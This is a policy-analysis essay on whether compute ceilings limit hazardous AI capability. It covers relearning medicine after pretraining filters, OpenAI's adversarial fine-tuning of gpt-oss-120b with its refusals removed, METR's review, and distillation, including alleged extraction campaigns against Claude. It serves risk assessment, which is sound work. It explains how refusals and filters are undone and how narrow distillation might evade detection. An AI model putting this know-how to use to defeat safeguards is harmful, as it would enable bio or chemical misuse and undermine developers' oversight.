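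Before any fine-tuning, the largest blanked-out model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their results in other sciences barely changed. The medical handicap was greater in larger models.

When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to match an unfiltered model. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) puts that share at less than 0.2% of the pretraining tokens. A filter that slows a model's learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000 can therefore be reversed with relatively little compute. The factor measures how slowly a model learns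 medicine from text with the medicine removed, so it no longer applies once someone supplies medical text.

The effect of the finer filter did last longer. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained on blanked-out text needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn the subject as a model that had gone through unlearning, a treatment after pretraining meant to erase a subject. A model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

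Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. They removed the most medical fifth of the pretraining text, then at regular intervals during pretraining adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

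| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the largest model needed slightly less text than the smallest, although it had trained on about nine times as much. Suppression during pretraining reversed the trend, and the largest suppressed model needed about twenty times as much text as the filtered model of the same size. The comparison in the last row is slightly inexact because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression and heavier token filtering at that size to keep general performance comparable.

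All of these amounts are small in absolute terms. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to learn medicine from. Much of what the filtered models learned so quickly was probably the form of medical papers, meaning their vocabulary, layout and way of reporting results. The unfiltered models had no extra practice with such papers before the comparison, so matching their loss was easier than it sounds.

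Glarou and Jaggi's own results also support this. They kept fine-tuning the two largest suppressed models well after the models had recovered their ability to predict the text of medical papers. Even then, these models did worse on medical questions than filtered models that had received the same fine-tuning.

The small scale of these models also limits what a regulator can learn from them. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, nearly 8,000 times less than a ceiling of 10^24. Trends among models this small may not continue up to the ceiling. The trends already differ for another kind of model, as Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to relearn.

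### Why missing knowledge can return quickly

Marosi and Antal think this learning is fast because a model's progress on everything else partly substitutes for the data it missed, so it has less left to learn when it is trained on that data.

Their clearest case is chess. They trained small models on records of games but gave them no training on how to answer a check, which is a threat to the king that a player must respond to. The models still learned a great deal about those positions. When there were several legal replies, the one a 64-million-parameter model rated highest was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. But the model had not learned the rule itself, and it put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the threat.

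Marosi and Antal then restored the missing training data. The chess models reached the target level with less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained model of the same size would have needed. The figure is 3% to 8% if one counts a warm-up phase that used none of the restored data.

As a control, they invented an arbitrary rule by shuffling the labels of the moves. An untrained model learned the invented rule as easily as the real one, but models that already knew chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data for the invented one. This suggests that prior knowledge reduces the data needed to learn material that fits what the model already understands. General knowledge helps much less with an isolated fact, such as the date of a lighthouse.

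The discount also grew as models improved. In chess and ordinary web text, the data needed fell about tenfold for each unit by which the model's general progress exceeded the required level. (Each unit is a step on a logarithmic scale that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7.) A model with 7 billion parameters regained a programming language in the same way after nearly all documents about that language had been removed from its pretraining text.

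If this holds for hazardous subjects, a compute ceiling would still be useful after a model's release, because limiting the model's general ability would make it harder to add knowledge through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could still add that knowledge, though, and would become easier as developers got more general ability out of the same compute.

Marosi and Antal also give a formula that shows why a leaky filter achieves less than one might expect. If f is the share of relevant training examples that remains, then

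odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

where odds(1) are the odds of a correct answer from a fully trained model and odds(0) from one with none of the examples, both at the same stage of general progress. Suppose these are 20 to 1 and 1 to 1. With a tenth of the examples left, the odds are 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 to 1. The model then answers correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the fully trained model and 50% for the one with no examples. A tenth of the examples has closed more than half the gap. The formula worked without adjustment for the chess rule and for the capitals of countries, but missed by more for other skills until Marosi and Antal fitted it to each.

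In most of these experiments, the withheld material was still in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict it. This probably made relearning easier than it would be after real filtering.

### When specialist training adds little

Developers have built many medical models by training general ones further on medical text, often with disappointing results. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared such models with the general models they came from, choosing the best prompt for each separately. With three worked examples before each question, the medical language models did better in about 12% of comparisons, tied in about half and did significantly worse in about 38%.

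This does not contradict the filtering experiments. The general models had probably already been trained on much of the public medical literature, so the extra training had little to add, whereas a filtered model lacks knowledge that the same text can supply. The models in that comparison are old, but the reasoning probably applies more strongly to recent ones, which train on far more text. Unless the developer filtered it out, a current open-weight model's training data probably already includes much of the open literature in any branch of biology or chemistry, and further training on the same papers may do little more than improve recall of details the model has partly learned.

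Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, only some of which it already knew. It learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to give wrong answers about things it had known before. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that models mostly acquire facts in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

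That study used short questions and answers, which are a poor way to teach a subject. Longer texts that state the same fact in several contexts may work better. But the side effect also appears with scientific papers. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered model that regained its biology score lost about a point and a half on general academic knowledge. A model that has learned more facts but also makes more confident mistakes may be no better for someone who can't check its answers.

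Training on one kind of problem also tends to improve a model only on that kind of problem. Marosi and Antal took a chess model that had never seen a check and trained it to answer checks from one type of piece, whose checks can never be blocked. The model learned to answer new checks of that type but did not learn the general problem of protecting the king. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new positions of the type it was trained on, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal answer.

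### What literature alone can teach

Fine-tuning on specialist literature helps most when the model is already strong in related subjects, the text contains the facts it lacks, and the task is to recall them. Filtering a subject out of pretraining creates these conditions, because the model keeps its general ability and lacks only that subject. The same conditions arise when the literature appeared after the model's training data ended or was never public.

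Judgement is harder to get from papers. A published method usually describes the version that worked and leaves out the failed attempts, along with much of what an experienced scientist notices at the bench, and troubleshooting depends on that missing information. Programming is also a skill, and the programming language did return in Marosi and Antal's experiment. But source code is what programmers produce, so a model that trains on it is practising the task itself, whereas a biology paper only describes work done elsewhere.

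The evidence is thin. O'Brien and colleagues measured factual knowledge, and the medical studies mostly measured how well a model predicts text or answers exam questions. None of these studies tested a model on troubleshooting problems like SecureBio's before and after training on literature alone. Better recall should help a little with troubleshooting, since a model can't diagnose a fault in a method it has no information about. A large improvement would probably require training on worked problems and a way to mark the answers.

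## How far did a well-funded attempt raise one released model?

In the summer of 2025, shortly before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, and separately in cybersecurity, to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. The biology training gave the model practice at solving laboratory problems, which scientific papers provide little of. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that in biology the trained model came close to o3, a closed OpenAI model from the first half of 2025, but did not clearly surpass it. Most of the improvement came from removing the model's refusals and letting it search the web.

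### How OpenAI set up the test

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually estimated the danger by how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues consider this measure flawed because a determined person can take the weights and remove the refusals, so they tried to act as that person would.

The main method was reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. It suits troubleshooting because a model can practise finding faults if given a supply of problems with known answers.

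Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and the means to collect specialist data, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They also assumed a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They do not present that figure as the cost of their own run, and OpenAI's model card leaves cost estimates for later work.

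Some of the assumptions favored the adversary. OpenAI's specialists did the training with the company's most effective methods, which an outsider could not simply buy for the same money. Assembling some of the training material also took more expertise than a novice would have.

The team made two versions of the model that no longer refused requests, and also trained one of them on biology problems while it used a web browser. They ran both at the highest reasoning setting and, for tests with published answers, blocked websites that might contain the answers.

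OpenAI wanted to know whether the second version would reach the "High" level in its safety policy. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. In July 2025 it had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

### What the trained model could do

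OpenAI's four internal biology tests gave mixed results. The table compares the trained version of gpt-oss-120b with o3, three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), and human experts.

| Internal test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on misuse-related biology | Below | No clear difference from any of the three | Above (experts scored about 20%) |
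| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 | Above the top-fifth mark (63%), below the experts' consensus score (80%) |
| Repairing published protocols | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below |
| Finding faults in private protocols | Below | Clearly above all three | Below |

The one-point lead over o3 is probably noise. Wallace and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss from just before its training ended. When OpenAI repeated the comparison with the finished release, o3 came first on that test too.

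The protocol tests are the more interesting result because the model still fell short of experts after the team added training aimed specifically at that weakness. One of the two tests has only 52 questions. If we treat them as a sample of all the problems the test might have included, a score near the expert mark of 36.4% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the model's shortfall on that test alone would not be strong evidence. The evidence is stronger because the model also fell short on the other protocol test, which has different questions and a different group of experts.

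SecureBio, working with OpenAI, ran four of its own tests on the trained model. On average, the model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio's wider assessment also included longer design tasks and manual probing by experts. According to OpenAI's summary of that assessment, the trained model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". Both findings could be right, since a model can match another on separate questions but make more mistakes in a long piece of work.

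The lead over DeepSeek is also somewhat uncertain because of the browsing set-up used for DeepSeek, as OpenAI acknowledges. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's tests, but they were competitive with the trained gpt-oss in OpenAI's follow-up comparisons.

### Lost refusals or new ability?

The most dramatic gain was on the long written answers. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused, while the trained model beat the expert score. Very little of that jump needs to be new knowledge. According to OpenAI, all the versions of gpt-oss without refusals could bring together relevant information across the whole range of questions, and so could the other open-weight models. (The gpt-oss versions had a browser, so the test does not establish how much of the information was already in their weights.)

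The released model rarely refused on the other three internal tests, so any improvement there must have come mostly from the browser or better biological ability. Wallace and colleagues first attribute the gains partly to lost refusals and partly to increased ability. Later, when discussing why their cybersecurity training achieved so little, they say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser.

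The study's cybersecurity results provide a rough check on this. The original model never refused those tasks, and browsing turned up information that helped with only about 4% of them, so neither of the main sources of improvement could contribute much. Further training in the subject raised scores on the hardest challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Biology may respond differently to training, but the results are consistent with this kind of training adding only a modest amount of specialist ability.

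An important reason the gain may have been small is that OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning before release, including training to use a browser. Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements from more of it. The same budget might add much more to an open-weight model that had received little post-training. The study therefore measures how much an adversary could add after a leading developer had already done most of the post-training. A compute ceiling that counted only pretraining would not limit that developer's post-training.

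### Voting, and half the biology data

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the model would do better with more computation when answering. They had it answer each multiple-choice question several times independently and took the most common answer. The score did not improve.

Majority voting helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts will be right about 68% of the time. If it picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. So if voting didn't change the score, the two effects may have cancelled out, or the model may have given nearly the same answers every time.

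This result comes from a single multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, so it is weak evidence about open-ended work. Such work has no fixed options to vote on, and extra attempts help mainly if there is a way to pick out the good ones. In cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether an attempt worked, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that about 367 attempts per challenge would bring gpt-oss to 75% on professional-level problems. A biologist with 367 suggested fixes for a failed experiment would have to test them in the lab.

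Wallace and colleagues also found no sign that cutting biology data from pretraining had weakened gpt-oss at biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets before pretraining gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After removing o4-mini's refusals too, the researchers compared the two models and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general scores would predict.

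They suggest that an adversary might therefore gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That seems too strong a reading. Halving a subject is a mild intervention, and the formula for leaky filters from the chess experiments gives an idea of how mild. With the same invented odds as before, 20 to 1 with all the examples and 1 to 1 with none, keeping half of them gives

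odds = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 to 1

The model would answer correctly about 91% of the time instead of 95%. A gap that small would be hard to detect between two models that also differ in other ways.

The possible gain is larger for the hazardous biosecurity text that OpenAI had filtered out altogether. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that additional pretraining on the filtered documents might achieve more than their reinforcement learning did, but they did not try it. The best-resourced public study of further training therefore left out the method that worked in *Deep Ignorance*. Combining the two kinds of training might also achieve more than either does alone.

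### Was this really the worst case?

OpenAI drew two conclusions, which need different evidence. The first was that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. The second was that even the trained version stayed below High.

Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, and on the internal tests they ran the open-weight models it was compared with as released and without a browser. This unequal treatment probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advantage, so its small lead is decent evidence for the first conclusion, that gpt-oss added little at the time.

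But because of the same choice, the study does not show how capable the rivals could have become with equal training. A regulator who sets a ceiling needs to know the highest capability any permitted model could reach, and the study provides that information for only one model.

Comparing each release only with existing models can also miss risk that builds up through small increases. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last, none of them advances the state of the art by much, but the tenth model scores 20 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

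The second conclusion is about absolute risk, and much of the evidence for it is a comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and the trained gpt-oss did not clearly exceed o3. This argument holds only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly, and it doesn't show how much the same training would improve a newer model. o3 was not OpenAI's most capable system by the time gpt-oss came out. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

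The study also provides almost no evidence about how further training could affect a model's competence with chemical weapons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, concluded that the trained model did not reach High for biological and chemical risk, which the company's policy treats as one category. But all five kinds of test the model card lists for this category concern biology.

### What outside reviewers could check

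OpenAI judged the safety of its own release, but it asked three outside parties to examine the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In October 2025, METR published an account of its part in the review.

METR's review was narrow. METR initially saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini, before OpenAI ran the final experiments on gpt-oss. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

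Within those limits, the review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. For example, METR found that an earlier version of the published-protocol test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models. OpenAI also added training that more closely resembled that test and reported results for a version of the model with only its refusals removed. METR considers five of the six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

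OpenAI was less willing to add tests, and by METR's count it adopted two of six such recommendations. It also declined to use a method that picks the best of several attempts in all its tests, because it expected little further gain. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

The urgent recommendation that remains partly open matters most for judging the result. METR asked OpenAI which scores would lead it to classify a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, the company said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

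The decision may depend on very few tests. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert mark on all of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests except the one on repairing published protocols. One reviewer proposed dropping that test from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measures something the other tests miss. Both positions are reasonable, but without the thresholds an outsider can't tell how close the trained gpt-oss came to being too dangerous to release.

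METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR also points out that a biology start-up with more than the assumed budget might retrain the model heavily for legitimate reasons and publish the new weights. Someone with far less money could then start from that improved model. OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider this, but it is a serious problem for any estimate based on what one adversary can afford, because somebody else may pay to add competence to an open-weight model.

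The abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* originally said that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the conference version, presented at ICLR in 2026, it says instead that the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited". That may well be true, but the study measured scores, and how scores translate into harm is uncertain. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio's work on AI, call the connection between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question in *2025 in Review* (2026), even though their organisation wrote many of the tests.

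### Has anyone repeated it on a newer model?

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such tests as necessary before releasing an open-weight model. It argues that ordinary tests, which only question the finished model, give a lower bound on its worst-case capabilities. Nobody appears to have published a similar biology study of an open-weight language model from 2026, although a limited search could have missed one.

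The government institutes have published work on other subjects. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes that test AI models, examined Kimi K3's cyber abilities. AISI, the British institute, also reported cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. CAISI, the American institute, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a late-2025 model, on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Government staff may have run biological tests that they prefer not to publish.

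SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares which requests 52 open and closed models refuse, including some models from 2026. It does not cover what the models could do after further training. The nearest later study of fine-tuning, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), used a model of genomes instead of a language model.

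In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion parameters, and it has published the model's biology and chemistry scores. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* page reproduces, includes three of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI used. Muse Glimmer scored 41.5% on general molecular biology and 52.3% on laboratory work with human pathogens, both well above SecureBio's expert reference scores. Meta also tested Kimi K3. Kimi K3's molecular biology score of 58.9% almost matches the 59.3% that Reflection AI found, so at least that result does not depend on one company's testing.

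Meta's argument for releasing Muse Glimmer resembles OpenAI's. Meta found the model about as capable as others of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones, and concluded that it was unlikely to enable new threats. But the card mentions no attempt to train the model further for misuse, so its scores measure only the capability an adversary would start with.

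## Can a smaller model inherit competence from a stronger one?

OpenAI improved gpt-oss by having it practise on problems with known answers. Distillation is a shortcut that trains a weaker model on a stronger model's solutions. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their best models. It works well for general abilities, but it requires a stronger model, and a compute ceiling would restrict training one.

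### Two ways to copy a teacher

In one method, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training shows a model only the token that came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show how reasonable each alternative would have been.

At each position in the text, the training software measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, using a quantity called a divergence:

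D = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, Q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows fastest when the student gives a very low probability to a token that the teacher gives a high probability.

Suppose a sentence begins "The heron waded into the", and for the next word the teacher gives 50% to "river", 30% to "reeds" and 20% to "shallows", while the student gives them 80%, 10% and 10%. If the text continues with "river", ordinary training would make the student even surer of "river". Training it to match the teacher would lower its probability for "river" and raise the other two.

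In the other method, the teacher generates text, such as answers or worked solutions, and the student trains on it. Matching probabilities normally requires the teacher's weights or a service that reveals its probabilities, but this method needs only the text. The teacher can also score the student's own attempts, and developers can use those scores to train the student with reinforcement learning.

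### What the student's compute count leaves out

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the computation behind a distilled model into three parts. With the same rule of thumb that gives 6ND, their formula becomes

total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher on the student's text to get the teacher's probabilities, and the third is for training the teacher.

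Take the earlier example of a model with 70 billion parameters as the teacher, and give it a student with 8 billion parameters that trains on one trillion tokens:

| Part | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Running the teacher | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Training the teacher | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The student's own training accounts for less than 1% of the total compute. Unless the law also counts the teacher's compute, the student's training could use twenty times as much compute as it did and still stay under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, even though the teacher is far above that ceiling.

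Training an existing model on written answers takes much less compute. If the same student had already finished pretraining, training it on another billion tokens of a teacher's answers would take about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP. The sixteen chips that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored could do that in under two hours.

Qwen3-4B, the only model in the earlier table below 10^24 FLOP, is an example. Its developer, Alibaba, reported in 2025 that it had distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from two larger ones, first by training them on the larger models' written answers and then by training them to match the larger models' output probabilities. If the larger models also trained on 36 trillion tokens, they used about 4.8 × 10^24 and 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed Qwen3-4B but neither of its teachers.

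### How much do students gain?

Pistillo and Villalobos collected earlier results on general language tasks. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched models trained without distillation while using 60% less training compute. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for a reduction in training compute of up to about tenfold.

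The tenfold figure is much less certain than the 60%. It rests partly on students that are about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller model doesn't necessarily match its teacher or need proportionally less compute. MiniMA, another example, took 50 times less compute, but it came from a line of work that builds a student by removing parts of the teacher and training what remains. Some of that saving probably came from reusing the teacher's weights.

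The best-known results for reasoning come from DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025 along with six smaller models fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1. DeepSeek reported that the fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters solved about 73% of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with about 80% for R1. A model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning solved only 47%. The 26-point gap between the two smaller models is large, even though the competition has only thirty problems.

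Similarly, Alibaba later reported that its small Qwen3 models performed better after distillation than after its full post-training procedure, and that distillation took about a tenth of the chip time.

Mathematics may be unusually well suited to distillation. A student model can use the same habits of reasoning, such as trying a second approach and checking the result, on thousands of problems. Facts have to be learned one by one, and a small model has less room for them. This fits the gap that Zhang and colleagues found between small models' scores in mathematics and in academic knowledge. A small model distilled for a specialist field should therefore inherit more of its teacher's reasoning than of its knowledge.

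### When a better teacher stops helping

Busbridge and colleagues ran the most systematic tests of when distillation is worthwhile. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of web text. The students learned only by matching their teachers' probabilities. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted a student's loss to within about 1%, including for some models stronger than those used to fit it.

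According to the formula, the teacher affects the student's loss only through its own loss, so a large teacher with little training and a smaller one with more training are equally useful if they predict text equally well. The student's loss also depends on how closely the student can imitate the teacher, which improves as the student gets larger or trains on more text.

But beyond a certain point, a better teacher makes the student worse, an effect the researchers call the capacity gap. As a teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a weak student to reproduce, and eventually the student loses more from poor imitation than it gains from better instruction.

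*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* had earlier proposed that a student's size determines the best size for its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues argue that size is only part of the explanation, because the best teacher depends on how well each model can learn. More training text can therefore help a student benefit from a better teacher.

The capacity gap is unlikely to make a compute ceiling much more effective, because developers can choose a weaker teacher or a larger student. Even a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP permits a model with 70 billion parameters if it trains on less text, and that is more than five times the size of the largest model in these experiments.

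With enough text or compute, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation for a model of the same size. Distillation lets the model reach a given loss with less compute, but it doesn't improve the best loss possible for its size. Distillation is therefore more useful for getting around a ceiling on compute than a limit on the number of parameters. However, a parameter limit would also stop developers from training large models, even briefly.

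Distillation saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, distillation always produced a worse model than using the same total compute for ordinary training.

These results are about predicting ordinary web text. They don't show how well a student would learn to solve specialist problems, and the experiments did not train students on answers the teacher had written.

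### A result from hazardous chemistry

A strong model can write out the troubleshooting reasoning that papers usually omit, so training a smaller model on its answers might teach it things that the literature alone would not.

Researchers reported in January 2026 that training open models on a stronger model's chemistry answers closed about 40% of the gap between them on hazardous tasks, while training on textbooks brought little or no improvement.

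The transfer is substantial but partial. If the open model had started at 20 points and the stronger model had scored 70, the open model would have reached 40. The percentage doesn't measure whether either model would be useful in real weapons work, or separate knowledge the open model acquired from ability it already had. Still, this is the most direct evidence that a stronger model can supply hazardous competence that training on specialist texts does not. The compute count of the model receiving that competence would not reflect the transfer.

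### Which teachers would a ceiling leave?

If a compute ceiling took effect everywhere and everyone obeyed it, no one could train a teacher much stronger than existing models, except by finding better methods that stay within the limit. Distillation would then spread the abilities of the strongest existing models more than it would extend them.

A student model can sometimes surpass its teacher, as happened in some of the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, and reinforcement learning can add to what a student inherits. But under a compute ceiling, a developer could no longer improve its small models every few months just by waiting for a better large one.

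An exemption from the ceiling would weaken this effect. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large "incognito" teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student that stays below the legal threshold. Under an outright ceiling, the developer could train that teacher only by secretly violating the ceiling or getting a permit. If a government allowed a few laboratories to train larger models for medicine or defence, it would also have to control what those models' outputs were used to train.

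The models trained before the ceiling would remain the larger problem, and how much depends on who controls them.

Nobody can restrict access to a teacher model once its weights are public. By the central estimates, six of the seven models in the earlier table are above 10^24 FLOP, but a ceiling at that level would come too late because they have already been released. A regulator could ask websites to remove the files, but could not recover the copies that people have already downloaded.

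Someone who has the teacher's weights can simply run the teacher, so distillation adds little to what that person can do, but it makes the competence cheaper to use and easier to hide. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy, at half a byte per parameter, takes about 1.4 terabytes. A student with 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The student would probably lack some of the teacher's knowledge, but its user would not need a machine that a chip inspector might notice.

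### Can a monitored service protect its teacher?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, close accounts and look for signs of copying. The 2026 disputes give some idea of how well these measures work against well-resourced competitors.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which reportedly ran for about six weeks and used almost 25,000 accounts.

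| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |

These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, repeats them but notes that nobody has independently verified them.

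If they are roughly right, monitoring can detect copying without reliably preventing it. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within a day. The alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced stronger detection and access controls.

OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress in February, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

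The US government took up these complaints in April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions against organisations that copy models this way, and the White House issued a memorandum on the subject the next day. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that the memorandum's author, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities. He also warned that the copying lets developers strip out safeguards.

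In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six firms and described distillation as the core of those firms' development strategy. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data taken from other models. Counting only the compute used to train a distilled model is misleading in the same way, because it leaves out the compute used for the teacher model.

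Parts of the advisory may be unreliable. NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1, so that entry or the dates must be wrong.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common and neutral technique and says American companies have disclosed using it on Chinese models. The two governments disagree about what happened and what is legitimate, but both treat distillation as a useful way to improve models.

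It is harder to establish how much the alleged copying helped. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. SCSP reports that Kimi K3 scored 158 and Claude Fable 5 scored 163 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, but warns that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of a developer's own engineering.

Kimi K3 is also a very large model, so its success is weak evidence of what a small student model could inherit. Anthropic argues that copying on this scale still requires advanced chips. That is plausible for a company that also has to train a huge student model and put it through reinforcement learning, but much less true of someone who downloads a finished model and trains it on a modest collection of answers.

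The amount of text involved may be small compared with a pretraining dataset. NSA, CISA and FBI describe billions of tokens across all six firms. Even ten billion would be less than a thousandth of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. A regulator who watched only for large training runs would be unlikely to notice the extra training.

None of the abilities in the table is biological or chemical. The campaigns therefore suggest that determined companies can collect general answers in bulk, but they are weak evidence about hazardous subjects. A service can also refuse dangerous requests, although refusals may not block everything useful. However, Anthropic detects copying partly by its volume and repetition, and collecting answers on one narrow subject might take far fewer exchanges and so be harder to detect.

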